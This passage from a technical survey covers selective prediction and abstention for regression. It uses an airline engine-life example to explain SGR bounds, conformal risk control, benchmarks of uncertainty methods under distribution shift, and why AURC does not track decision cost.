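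The value of $\delta$ limits the chance that the calibration engines happened to contain unusually few errors, which would make the threshold too lenient. It is not an error rate for the predictions. SGR divides $\delta$ by the number of tests because any one of them could be misleading. If the airline had fixed the first threshold in advance and tested only that one, 12 errors in 500 would have given a bound of 3.9% instead of 4.8%. With ten tests and $\delta = 0.001$, the bound would be about 6%, and that threshold would fail.

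As published, the algorithm returns the last threshold it tested, even if that threshold failed. Keeping the passing threshold with the highest coverage is safer. The guarantee still applies, because the bounds hold for all the tested thresholds at once.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested SGR on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 calibration images and $\delta = 0.001$. With a target error rate of 1%, the network answered 78% of the images, and its error rate on the separate test half was 0.92%. But their reported bound of 0.99% does not follow from their formula. The threshold accepted 3,911 calibration images with an error rate of 0.79%, or 31 errors, and with $\delta$ divided among 13 tests, the formula gives a bound of about 1.5%. If the true error rate were 0.99%, 31 or fewer errors would occur about 12% of the time, far more often than the 0.1% that $\delta$ allows. The test result is still good, but the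 calibration data did not support a 1% limit at the stated confidence.

The guarantee holds for any uncertainty measure, even a bad one. A worse ordering just means that the system answers fewer inputs, or none.

### What conformal risk control adds

The binomial formula in SGR works only if each prediction is either right or wrong. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, gave a guarantee for losses of any size up to a known maximum $B$. Applied to abstention, with a loss of zero whenever the model abstains, their method uses the highest threshold $\tau$ for which

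$$\frac{1}{n+1}\Big(\sum_{i:\,u(x_i)\le\tau}\ell_i + B\Big) \le \alpha.$$

The expected loss on the next engine is then at most $\alpha$.

To see why, suppose we add the next engine to the $n$ calibration engines. If the data are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the $n+1$ engines is equally likely, the next engine is equally likely to be any of them, so its expected loss is the average over the whole group. The airline doesn't know the next engine's loss, so it assumes the largest possible loss, $B$. This can only make the threshold stricter, and a stricter threshold can't raise the loss because abstaining counts as zero.

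This rule controls the generalised risk. If $\alpha$ is 100 squared flights and the model answers for only 20% of the engines, the selective risk for those engines could be as high as 500 squared flights. In *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, Bai and Jin (2026) recommend controlling generalised risk when there is a fixed risk budget, and limiting selective risk when a system should answer only low-risk cases.

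Selective risk is harder to control because, as with measure P, a stricter threshold can raise it. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that their method can fail by almost any amount for losses that behave this way. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) attributes the difficulty to the fact that coverage, the denominator of selective risk, is also random.

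Two recent papers offer ways around this problem. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) shows that the error rate stays near the target if adding or removing one calibration case barely moves the threshold. The user lowers the target error rate by a correction that measures this instability. On ImageNet, with 1,000 calibration images and a target accuracy of 90%, the estimated correction was only 0.006. Accuracy on the answered images was slightly below 90% without the correction and slightly above 90% with it. Angelopoulos estimates the correction by resampling the calibration data and leaves to future work a proof that this estimate is reliable.

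Bai and Jin consider a batch of new cases and bound the expected average loss on those the system answers. They give each case a number whose product with the unknown loss is at most one on average, so a large number is evidence of a small loss. The system answers the cases with the largest numbers. A batch with no answers counts as zero loss, which matters when batches are small. If the system answers something in only one batch out of ten, the average loss in that batch could be ten times the limit. With large batches, this expected loss approaches the ordinary selective risk.

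These guarantees are also weaker than SGR's in one respect. SGR limits the chance of getting a bad threshold, while conformal risk control limits the average loss over all the calibration sets the user might have drawn. An airline calibrates once and must use the threshold it gets. In one of Angelopoulos and colleagues' experiments, a system marked tumours in images, and the loss was the share of tumour pixels it missed, with a target of 10%. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the mean loss was 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so the loss must have exceeded 10% in many splits. On ImageNet, a method with a high-probability guarantee like SGR's was much more cautious than either version of Angelopoulos's method.

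### Why squared error is harder to bound

Squared error generally has no maximum, so a finite sample can't put an upper bound on its mean. Suppose the prediction for one in 2,000 answered engines is off by 1,000 flights. These errors add 500 squared flights to the selective risk, but a calibration set of 1,000 answered engines has a 61% chance of containing none of them. It would then look the same as a set from a fleet without such errors.

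A known maximum loss, $B$, solves this in principle, but a large $B$ leaves little room for the losses on calibration engines. Suppose that predictions and true lives both lie between 0 and 300 flights, so that no squared error can exceed 90,000. With 1,000 calibration engines and a limit of 100 on the generalised risk, the losses on the answered calibration engines plus $B$ may total at most 100,100. The allowance for the next engine, $B$, takes up 90,000 of this, so the model can answer for very few engines. With 10,000 calibration engines, it would take up only 9% of the permitted total. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) notes that the method uses the same $B$ at every setting, even where the possible loss is much smaller, and constructs less wasteful rules.

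Bai and Jin include squared error among their examples, but they too assume that the loss is bounded, and rescale it to lie between 0 and 1. The airline could bound its loss by counting every error above 50 flights as 50. The guarantee would then hold for the capped loss, but it would not limit how large the errors above 50 flights could be.

Counting errors above 30 flights, as in the SGR example, has the same weakness. So does bounding a quantile of the loss instead of the mean, as *Quantile Risk Control* (2022) does. An airline could use this method to support a statement such as "90% of predictions are off by at most 25 flights", which doesn't require a maximum loss. This may be more useful for planning than a limit on the mean squared error, but the other 10% of predictions could be off by any amount.

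### Areas and guarantees in a study of molecules

*When should we trust the annotation?* (Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues, 2026) reports both normalised AURC and the coverage that SGR allows at a given target risk. The task is to identify molecules from mass spectra, which record the masses of a molecule's fragments. A model ranks up to 256 candidate molecules for each spectrum, and the answer counts as correct if the true molecule is among the top 1, 5 or 20.

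The table shows the results for their stronger model, an ensemble of five networks. They chose the uncertainty measure for each task on separate validation data, set the thresholds on half of the test spectra with $\delta = 0.001$, and measured coverage and error on the other half.

| Correct if the true molecule is in the | Error rate when answering everything | Normalised AURC | Coverage at a 20% target | Error rate at that threshold | Coverage at a 50% target |
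|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 83% | 0.356 | 5% | 13% | 18% |
| Top 5 | 64% | 0.317 | 15% | 17% | 56% |
| Top 20 | 43% | 0.320 | 42% | 17% | Almost 100% |

The normalised AURC is nearly the same for the top-5 and top-20 tasks, yet at a target risk of 20% the system can answer almost three times as many spectra in the top-20 task. Because the score is normalised for the predictor's error rate, it doesn't show how many answers a user will get. When the model had to name the exact molecule and the target risk was 10%, SGR found no usable threshold. Jürgens and colleagues attribute such low coverage to the difficulty of the task rather than to the uncertainty measures.

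Their comparison of measures agrees with the earlier results on classification and regression. Total uncertainty about the candidate ranking did best in most cases and always did better than its epistemic part alone. Uncertainty about which chemical substructures the molecule contains worked about as well as random choice for deciding when to trust the ranking, with normalised AURCs of 0.91 to 0.97 for the stronger model.

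The error rate on the held-out spectra stayed below the target wherever SGR found a threshold. This check is weaker than it looks because SGR's formula requires independent cases. The 17,556 test spectra come from only 2,998 molecules, and the model probably tends to get spectra of the same molecule right or wrong together. Unless the split keeps each molecule's spectra in the same half, many molecules will appear in both the calibration and held-out halves. As with the bootstrap, an airline with several recordings per engine should split its data by engine.

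### What the guarantees assume

All of these guarantees require the calibration cases to represent the cases the system will handle. SGR assumes independent draws from one distribution, and conformal risk control assumes exchangeability. The predictor and the uncertainty measure must also be fixed before calibration, so an airline that retrains its model needs a new threshold.

Selection itself can break the assumption. If the airline calibrates its prediction intervals on all engines but uses them only for engines on which the model gives an answer, the two groups are no longer comparable. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) identifies this problem and starts from a selection rule that treats calibration cases and new cases the same way.

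Even when the assumptions hold, the guarantee applies to the average error rate over the answered inputs, not to each input. Suppose 90% of the engines the model answers for are of a type with a 1% error rate, and the other 10% are of a type with a 40% error rate. The overall error rate is 4.9%, which meets a 5% target despite the much higher rate for the second type.

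## What happens to abstention in regression when conditions change?

An airline that calibrates its model on this year's engines will use it on next year's, which may fly hotter routes, run longer between overhauls, or develop faults that nobody has recorded. Distribution shift is a difference like this between the data used to build and test a model and the data it is later applied to. How much abstention can help depends on what has changed.

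### What can change, and what a measure can detect

Suppose the airline moves aircraft to hot routes that it already flies occasionally. The mix of sensor readings changes, but engines with the same readings still last as long on average as before. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) calls this covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of the inputs changes while the distribution of the outcome given the input stays the same. The expected loss at each $x$ is therefore unchanged, and so is the best order for rejecting engines.

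Selective risk can still rise when the abstention threshold stays the same. Suppose the model answers for two groups of engines, with expected squared errors of 100 and 900. If 80% of the answered engines come from the first group, the selective risk is 260. If new routes reverse the proportions, it rises to 740.

The airline can estimate the new risk before any of the new engines wear out. Let $w(x)$ be the likelihood ratio, meaning how common the readings $x$ are on the new routes relative to the old ones. Then

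$$\text{new selective risk} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[w(X)\,\ell(f(X),Y)\,g(X)]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[w(X)\,g(X)]}.$$

An old engine counts three times if readings like its own are three times as common on the new routes.

This calculation fails if the new routes are hotter than any the airline has flown, because the old data include no engines from such routes to reweight. The model must then extrapolate. A measure can still detect that the readings are unfamiliar, for instance from their distance to the training data. But their unfamiliarity doesn't determine the size of the error, since the trend the model learned may or may not continue.

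The relation between readings and remaining life can also change. Suppose a supplier switches to a cheaper alloy, and engines now last 30 fewer flights than earlier engines with the same readings. If the predictions used to be right on average, the expected squared error for every engine rises by 900. An uncertainty measure that uses only the readings gives each engine the same score as before, so the model answers for the same engines. The airline can detect this change only from outcomes or from information not in the readings.

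### An early benchmark on images

Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023), in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, tested ten methods on eight image data sets. Two were artificial: counting cells and estimating the angle of a chair. In the other six, the networks estimated:

- the wealth of a region from satellite images, in different African countries from those in the training data
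- the volume of the heart's left ventricle, with training on contracted hearts and testing on relaxed ones
- the size of brain tumours, with a random split of the scans and so little shift
- the size of skin lesions, with training images from Austria and test images from Australia
- the area of cell nuclei in tissue from different hospitals
- the area of buildings, with training on two American cities and testing on rural Austria

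Five methods, including fixed-width conformal intervals, quantile regression and ensembles, made a prediction for every image. The other five added a rejection rule to a network that outputs a normal distribution, or to an ensemble of such networks. Some rules rejected images with high predicted variance or strong disagreement within the ensemble. Others rejected images whose features, as computed by the network, were unlike those of the training images.

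Gustafsson and colleagues used validation images from the training conditions to adjust each method's intervals to contain 90% of the true values, and to set each rejection threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores. Without a shift, the model should therefore answer about 95% of images, and its intervals should still contain 90% of the true values. They then applied the same adjustments and thresholds to the test images.

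The table shows the results for the single network with a normal output. The "density" rule rejects images whose features are rare in the training data.

| Data | Interval coverage, no rejection | Interval coverage, density rule | Share answered, density rule | Interval coverage, variance rule | Share answered, variance rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells, no shift | 90% | 91% | 95% | 90% | 96% |
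| Cells, wider range of counts | 54% | 89% | 54% | 69% | 69% |
| Heart volume | 73% | 75% | 71% | 75% | 69% |
| Skin lesions | 80% | 82% | 85% | 80% | 78% |
| Cell nuclei | 59% | 60% | 91% | 59% | 99.9% |
| Buildings | 70% | 77% | 65% | 73% | 71% |

On the shifted cell images, the density rule worked almost perfectly. The training images contained 51 to 150 cells and the test images 1 to 200, so about half the test images were outside the training range. The rule rejected 46% of all test images. Judging from the averages, the intervals for the rejected images would have covered only about 14% of the true values.

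On the heart images, the same rule rejected 29%, but the intervals would have contained the true value for about 68% of those images, not much less than the 75% for the images it kept. The rule found images that looked new, but these were mostly not the ones with bad intervals. On the building images, a rule based on the distance to the nearest training images lowered interval coverage from 70% to 65%.

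The variance rule failed differently on the cell nuclei, where it rejected only 0.1% of images. It should have rejected about 5% even without a shift, and the intervals missed 41% of the true values. A hospital that monitored the rejection rate would have seen fewer rejections than usual and no sign that the intervals were failing.

None of the ten methods reached 90% interval coverage on any of the six real data sets. Gustafsson and colleagues don't explain the gap between artificial and real images, but suggest that real images may need better models of which inputs are normal. Another possible reason is that little besides the cell count changes in the artificial images, so an unfamiliar image is also one that the network hasn't learned to count. With real images, a new hospital can change how an image looks without affecting the prediction.

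These results come from one network architecture and images of 64 by 64 pixels, so they don't show what current networks can do. On the shifted data, the benchmark reports interval coverage but not the error of the answered predictions, so it can't show how selective risk changed.

### Seven engineering data sets, three degrees of shift

A preprint by Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, comes much closer to the airline's problem. It compared twelve methods on seven public data sets.

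| Data | What the model predicts | Training conditions | Conditions under hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | Strength | Up to 28 days old | More than 28 days old |
| Energy | Heating load of a building | Glazing up to 25% | Glazing of 40% |
| Power plant | Electrical output | Coolest 75% of hours | Hottest 25% of hours |
| Yacht | Water resistance of a hull | Froude number (a scaled speed) up to 0.35 | Above 0.35 |
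| Naval | Wear of a ship turbine's compressor | Up to 21 knots | 24 to 27 knots |
| C-MAPSS | Remaining life of simulated jet engines | One type of fault | A second type of fault as well |
| Air Quality | Carbon monoxide, from a cheap sensor | Before 1 December 2004 | From 1 December 2004 |

Hard shift means extrapolation in the first five data sets. In the last two, the inputs overlap with the training data, but their relation to the outcome changes.

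Each data set also has a version without shift, which uses held-out data from the training conditions, and a version with soft shift, where training and test data usually cover the same range in different proportions. If $z$ is the shift variable in standard deviations from its mean, the likelihood ratio is proportional to $e^{1.5z}$, so a hot hour at $z = 1$ gets about 20 times the weight of a cool one at $z = -1$. C-MAPSS has no such variable, so its soft version adds a fifth of the engines from the second set to the training data.

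The target coverage for all intervals was 95%. Lawal and colleagues tuned each method using only data from the training conditions, as an airline would have to, and repeated everything with five random seeds. The table gives mean coverage over the seven data sets. Width is the average interval width divided by the full range of outcomes.

| Method | No shift | Soft shift | Soft shift, worst subgroup | Hard shift | Width, hard shift |
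|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Bayesian neural network | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Network with random units switched off | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| NGBoost (trees with a normal output) | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Quantile random forest | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
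| LightGBM quantile trees | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Quantile network | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| Conformal, constant width | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| Conformal quantile trees | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Weighted conformal quantile trees, answered points only | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.36 |

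Without shift, the four conformal methods had coverage of at least 0.946 on every data set. Under soft shift, average coverage fell only slightly, but most methods covered 0.05 to 0.10 less in their worst subgroup than on average. The ensemble, for example, covered 0.91 on average and 0.81 in its worst subgroup. The subgroups were bands of the shift variable on three data sets and bands of another quantity on the rest, such as remaining life for the jet engines.

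Under hard shift, the eleven methods that always answer had coverage between 0.40 and 0.75. Their coverage averaged 0.46 on the five extrapolation tasks, where individual results ranged from 0 to 1, and 0.81 on the two tasks where the relation changed. The ranking of the methods also changed. Gaussian processes had the highest coverage overall but the lowest on Air Quality.

A test on the methods' ranks found no consistent difference between the methods under hard shift ($p = 0.63$). The ranks came from an interval score that adds a penalty for each miss to the interval's width. With only seven data sets, such a test could detect only large differences, so the methods may still differ in quality, but the table is a poor basis for choosing one.

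Intervals tended to lose more coverage where prediction errors grew more, with a rank correlation of 0.74 across 77 pairs of method and data set. Under hard shift, the typical error was 1.4 times its normal size on the power plant and jet engine data sets, but 70 times on Yacht. On Air Quality, coverage was already low in December and stayed low through March, so data from the months before did not indicate that it would be low.

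### Why the intervals failed

A tree model splits inputs at thresholds, such as 20% glazing, and gives every input beyond the last threshold the same prediction and the same interval. On Energy, two tree models predicted an average heating load of 22.8 at 40% glazing, the value they had learned at 25%, while the true average was 25.4. All five tree-based methods had coverages of 0.02 to 0.04 there, and 0.00 on Yacht. Conformal calibration did not help, because it only adds a margin that fits the errors inside the training range.

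This also makes the width of a tree's interval a poor basis for deciding when to abstain. Once the interval stops changing, a building far outside the range gets the same score as one just outside. Under hard shift, the median rank correlation between width and error was only 0.22 to 0.23 for the quantile trees.

Gaussian processes do widen as inputs move away from the data. They assume that outcomes at nearby inputs are similar, and a function called the kernel specifies how quickly the similarity fades. In the simplest case, with one noise-free training point at distance $d$ and the common squared-exponential kernel, the standard deviation is

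$$s\sqrt{1 - e^{-d^2/\ell^2}},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation far from any data and $\ell$ is the length-scale. Suppose the hottest training route is at 30 degrees and the new one is at 40. With a length-scale of 5 degrees, the standard deviation is already $0.99s$. With 20 degrees it is $0.47s$, so the interval is less than half as wide. Data from below 30 degrees may not settle which of the two is right at 40.

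In the benchmark, the default kernel covered every test point on Naval, but its intervals were twice as wide as the whole range of outcomes, making them useless to an engineer. When Lawal and colleagues chose the kernel using training data, coverage fell to 0.80 on Naval and rose from 0.08 to 0.48 on Energy.

Under hard shift, the ensemble of networks still ordered its predictions fairly well for abstention, with a median rank correlation of 0.65 between interval width and actual error. However, its 95% intervals had a coverage of only 0.60. If errors are normal, coverage falls to that level when the typical error is 2.3 times as large as the intervals imply.

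The risk-coverage curve would not show this because it depends only on the order of the predictions. But a variance threshold chosen before the shift would now accept predictions with much larger errors than the airline intended.

The same caution applies to *Benchmarking GNNs for OOD Materials Property Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), in which Tan, Liu and colleagues created 1,375 tasks from materials unlike those in the training data. They favour an uncertainty measure because it correlated most strongly with error on most of these tasks.

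Lawal and colleagues did not make risk-coverage curves a main outcome. A correlation over all test points is little evidence about the most certain ones, so it's unclear how low the ensemble's selective risk would have been if it had abstained on the points with the widest intervals.

### How weighted conformal regression abstains

The twelfth method in the benchmark can decline to answer. It builds on Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, who adapted conformal prediction to covariate shift by reweighting the calibration cases. For a new engine with readings $x$, it works as follows:

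1. Give each calibration engine a share of $w(x_i)/\big(\sum_j w(x_j) + w(x)\big)$.
2. Give the new engine the remaining share, $w(x)/\big(\sum_j w(x_j) + w(x)\big)$, and treat its unknown error as infinite.
3. Widen the interval until the margin covers errors that make up 95% of the total.

If the new engine's own share exceeds 5%, no finite margin is enough. The interval becomes infinite, and in practice the model abstains.

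Suppose the airline has 100 calibration engines, ten of them from hot routes, and hot routes will make up 55% of its flights instead of 10%. Each hot engine then has a weight of 5.5 and each of the others has a weight of 0.5, for a total of 100. A new hot engine has a share of $5.5/105.5 = 5.2\%$, so the model abstains on every one of them. With 200 calibration engines in the same proportions, the share is 2.7% and the model answers. This decision does not depend on the errors, so the method can abstain on engines that it predicts well and answer for engines with familiar readings that it predicts badly.

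A common summary of the weights is the effective sample size, $\big(\sum_j w(x_j)\big)^2 / \sum_j w(x_j)^2$, which is about 31 for the 100 engines. According to *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026), this summary is incomplete. In one comparison, three shifts with the same effective sample size had theoretical variances that differed by up to a factor of two, depending on whether the extra weight fell on large or small errors.

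The likelihood ratio is usually unknown, but we can estimate it by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If the classifier gives a probability $p$ that an input is new, the ratio is proportional to $p/(1-p)$. Tibshirani and colleagues tested this on measurements of aircraft wing noise, using 90% intervals. After an artificial covariate shift, ordinary conformal intervals covered 82.2% of the true values. Weighted intervals covered 90.8% with the exact ratios and 91.0% with estimated ratios.

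The guarantee holds only if the ratio is exact, the relation between input and outcome is unchanged, and every new input could also have occurred under the old conditions. Lawal and colleagues tested it with estimated ratios, both where the other two conditions hold and where they fail. In the table, "size" is the effective sample size, and coverage is measured only on answered points.

| Data | Size, soft | Abstained, soft | Interval coverage, soft | Size, hard | Abstained, hard | Interval coverage, hard |
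|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 38 | 26% | 0.95 | 60 | 97% | 0.67 |
| Energy | 12 | 54% | 0.94 | 47 | 100% | – |
| Power plant | 172 | 0% | 0.97 | 46 | 95% | 0.93 |
| Yacht | 7 | 76% | 0.90 | 10 | 100% | – |
| Naval | 130 | 0% | 0.94 | 86 | 100% | – |
| C-MAPSS | 203 | 1% | 0.96 | 367 | 37% | 0.97 |
| Air Quality | 125 | 0% | 0.97 | 33 | 68% | 0.95 |

Under soft shift, the method abstained often only when the effective sample was small. Better estimates of the ratio would not have reduced abstention. On the six data sets where Lawal and colleagues could calculate the exact ratios, the method abstained on 28% of points using those ratios, compared with 26% using the estimates.

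Under hard shift, the weighted method abstained on 85% of points on average, and on 98% in the five extrapolation tasks. That is the right response, but a much simpler rule would have been enough. In all five tasks the shift variable is one of the model's inputs, so rejecting anything outside the training range would have rejected every point. This rule would also have avoided the failure on Concrete, where the weighted method answered 3% of points and covered only 67% of them, though that coverage figure rests on about eight points per run. The true likelihood ratio is infinite there, but the classifier's smooth estimate apparently left some points with moderate weights.

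Effective sample size predicts these abstentions poorly. The method abstained on every point in Naval under hard shift, where the effective sample size was 86, but answered 74% of points in Concrete under soft shift, where it was only 38. The formula uses only the calibration engines' weights, while abstention also depends on the new engine's weight.

The intervals for answered points contained the true value 97% of the time on C-MAPSS and 95% on Air Quality. This is encouraging, but such coverage isn't guaranteed, because reweighting the inputs can't correct for a change in the relation between inputs and outputs. The benchmark includes no other abstaining method, so these results don't show how well other rejection rules would have worked.

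### Tuning and calibrating on the old data

An airline can't tune its model on data from conditions it hasn't met. Lawal and colleagues used interval scores from 280 combinations of method, data set and seed to check whether improvements on validation data from the training conditions carried over to new conditions.

| Test data | Rank correlation of validation gain and test gain | Tuned version beat the default |
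|---|---|---|
| No shift | 0.33 | 59% |
| Soft shift | 0.40 | 58% |
| Hard shift | 0.04 | 49% |

Under hard shift, tuning helped no more often than it hurt, but individual changes could be large. For example, the kernels chosen on training data made the conformal Gaussian process's score 60% better on Energy and 419% worse on Naval.

Calibration can also go wrong without any shift in conditions. In C-MAPSS, each engine contributes many rows, one per flight cycle. Lawal and colleagues compared calibrating on whole engines held out of training with calibrating on randomly chosen rows, which often came from engines in the training data. They then tested both on new engines.

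| Method | Interval coverage, whole engines | Interval coverage, rows | Worst life band, whole engines | Worst life band, rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal, constant width | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Conformal quantile trees | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Weighted conformal quantile trees | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.81 |

Rows from a familiar engine are easier to predict, so the calibration errors were too small. The resulting intervals were 10% to 30% narrower and would have looked better in a check on rows from the same engines.

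*Towards Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials via Pre-Training* (2026), which studies models of the forces between atoms, found that conformal calibration worked best when the calibration data matched the test data. It still improved most of the models when the two differed slightly.

### What no method could do, and what better ones might

Some of these failures are unavoidable. Two fleets could have engines that behave identically up to 30 degrees, but at 40 degrees last 20 fewer flights than at 30 degrees in one fleet and 200 fewer in the other. A model trained on data from below 30 degrees gives the same interval for both fleets, and for any finite interval there could be a fleet whose engines fall outside it. The same problem arises within the range of the training data if the relation between sensor readings and remaining engine life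 changes, because identical readings can then precede different outcomes. Without further information, a model can rule out these failures only by always abstaining.

The further information can come from engineering knowledge. Suppose engineers are sure that each extra degree changes the average life by at most two flights. If they are right, a tree model that repeats its 30-degree prediction at 40 degrees will miss the true average by at most 20 flights more than it did at 30 degrees.

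Better methods could help more under soft shift, because the old data contain relevant engines. The weighted method abstained on 76% of Yacht points even though it was valid in principle. Limiting the largest weights may help. In one example from *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026), a small group has a likelihood ratio of 21, so any guarantee scaled by the largest ratio is only as strong as one from a calibration set 21 times smaller. The paper uses a certified cap on the ratio to find which of several methods gives the narrowest valid intervals.

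Measuring new outcomes helps with every kind of shift. If an ensemble's uncertainties still rank the errors well, a few outcomes might be enough to correct their scale, though Lawal and colleagues did not test this. Detecting a large drop in coverage also takes few outcomes. Among ten independent engines, the chance of three or more misses is about 1% if 95% intervals achieve their stated coverage, and 83% if coverage has fallen to 60%. Detecting a fall to 90% with similar error rates would take about 250 engines.

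The airline may have to wait years for those outcomes, however, and the first will come from the engines that wear out soonest. Early results could therefore make the model look worse or better than it is for the rest of the fleet. The airline could avoid this bias by opening and inspecting a random sample of engines, including some for which the model would have given an answer.

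## Does a better curve lead to better decisions?

An airline that pays for each inspection wants to keep the total cost of errors and inspections low, but the measure with the lower AURC doesn't always lead to a lower total. In *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*, Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026) prove that when abstention has a fixed price, AURC can't reliably rank models by the cost of the decisions made with them. The proof doesn't cover an airline with a fixed number of inspectors.

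### When a score agrees with a decision

Suppose a model gives each engine a predicted life $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$, and an inspection costs $\lambda$, in squared flights. An airline that takes the forecast at face value follows Chow's rule and orders an inspection when $\sigma^2 > \lambda$. Once the engine has worn out after $y$ flights, its cost turns out to be

$$c_\lambda = \begin{cases} (y-\mu)^2 & \text{if } \sigma^2 \le \lambda \\ \lambda & \text{if } \sigma^2 > \lambda. \end{cases}$$

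The decision cost $C_\lambda$ is the average of this over the test engines, and Schneider and colleagues call its negative the utility.

People who design benchmarks rarely know the fee. Schneider and colleagues therefore give every possible fee a weight $\pi(\lambda)$ and average the decision cost over fees. They call a score $M$ decision-aligned if there is some weighting under which it ranks all possible sets of forecasts $f$ exactly as this average does, whatever the outcomes $y$:

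$$h_y\big(M(f,y)\big) = \int C_\lambda(f,y)\,\pi(\lambda)\,d\lambda.$$

The function $h_y$ lets the score have different units from the cost, but it must be strictly increasing, so two sets of forecasts with equal scores must have equal average costs. AURC fails this requirement because rescaling an uncertainty measure changes the cost without changing the curve. That failure could be blamed on poor calibration, but the fault identified in the paper's main argument has nothing to do with scale.

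### Why AURC can't follow a price

The argument goes as follows.

1. At a given fee, the cost of one engine depends only on its own forecast and its own outcome.
2. This remains true after averaging over fees.
3. If one engine's forecast changes and the others stay the same, the average cost therefore changes by an amount that doesn't depend on the others.
4. An aligned score rises and falls with the average cost, so the same change must always move it in the same direction.
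5. In AURC, an engine's weight depends on its rank, and its rank depends on the other engines' uncertainties. The same change can lower AURC in one fleet and raise it in another.

Two engines are enough to show this. In both versions of the example, the prediction for the first engine is off by 20 flights, so its squared error is 400, and its stated variance rises from 100 to 900. The second engine's stated variance stays at 400, but its prediction is off by 10 flights in one version and by 30 in the other.

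| Squared error, second engine | Stated variance, first engine | AURC | Decision cost at a fee of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 325 | 250 |
| 100 | 900 | 175 | 300 |
| 900 | 100 | 525 | 650 |
| 900 | 900 | 775 | 700 |

With the higher variance, the airline inspects the first engine for 500 instead of accepting an error of 400. The average cost rises by 50 in both versions, but AURC falls by 150 in one and rises by 250 in the other.

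Using a different fee doesn't give AURC's ranking either. At a fee of 300, the change saves 50 in both versions, and at fees below 100, or at 900 and above, it makes no difference. Any weighted average of the costs at different fees must also change the same way in both versions, so no choice of weights can reproduce the ranking.

Schneider and colleagues use the same argument to rule out calibration error, which depends on how engines fall into groups, and the AUROC for detecting errors, which depends on ranks. The argument shows that such scores will misrank some forecasts, but not how often this happens with real models.

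### What two ordinary scores assume about the fee

Mean squared error and the logarithmic score are averages over separate cases, so the argument doesn't rule them out. Mean squared error is the decision cost at an infinite fee, when the airline never inspects anything. It is the same for two models that make the same predictions with different variances, so it isn't aligned with decisions at finite fees.

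The logarithmic score is more interesting. Suppose that all fees and all stated variances are above some minimum $\varepsilon$, and that a fee of $\lambda$ gets the weight $\varepsilon/\lambda^2$. An engine with squared error $e$ goes to the inspector at fees below $\sigma^2$, and the airline uses the prediction at fees above it. Its average cost is then

$$\int_\varepsilon^{\sigma^2} \lambda\,\frac{\varepsilon}{\lambda^2}\,d\lambda + e\int_{\sigma^2}^\infty \frac{\varepsilon}{\lambda^2}\,d\lambda = \varepsilon\Big(\ln\sigma^2 - \ln\varepsilon + \frac{e}{\sigma^2}\Big).$$

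For a normal forecast, the logarithmic score is $\frac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi\sigma^2) + e/(2\sigma^2)$, which is the same expression after a shift and a rescaling. So a benchmark that ranks models by this score ranks them by decision cost, but with half the weight on fees between $\varepsilon$ and $2\varepsilon$. Schneider and colleagues call this weighting pathological because it assumes the fee for abstaining is almost zero. Without the minimum fee $\varepsilon$, the average cost is infinite and the result no longer holds.

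### Averaging over plausible fees

Their alternative is to choose a sensible weighting first and use the resulting average cost as the score. They call the results prior-weighted utility metrics. For regression with abstention, the metric is

$$M_\pi = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\int_0^{\sigma_i^2}\lambda\,\pi(\lambda)\,d\lambda + (y_i-\mu_i)^2\int_{\sigma_i^2}^\infty\pi(\lambda)\,d\lambda\Big].$$

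Suppose the airline thinks that fees of 500, 1,000 and 2,000 are equally likely. It would inspect an engine with a stated variance of 900 only at the lowest fee. If the squared error is 400, that engine costs the airline 500 at the lowest fee and 400 at the other two, an average of 433. If the stated variance were 3,000, the airline would inspect the engine at every fee and pay 1,167 on average.

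This kind of metric is defined so that better scores correspond to better decisions. It is also a proper scoring rule, so misreporting a model's forecast can't improve the score expected under that forecast.

In their experiments, Schneider and colleagues express the fee as a share of the variance of the outcomes and weight it with a Beta(2, 10) distribution, which peaks at 10% and has 90% of its weight between about 3% and 36%. If the remaining lives of the airline's engines have a standard deviation of 100 flights, those limits correspond to errors of about 18 and 60 flights.

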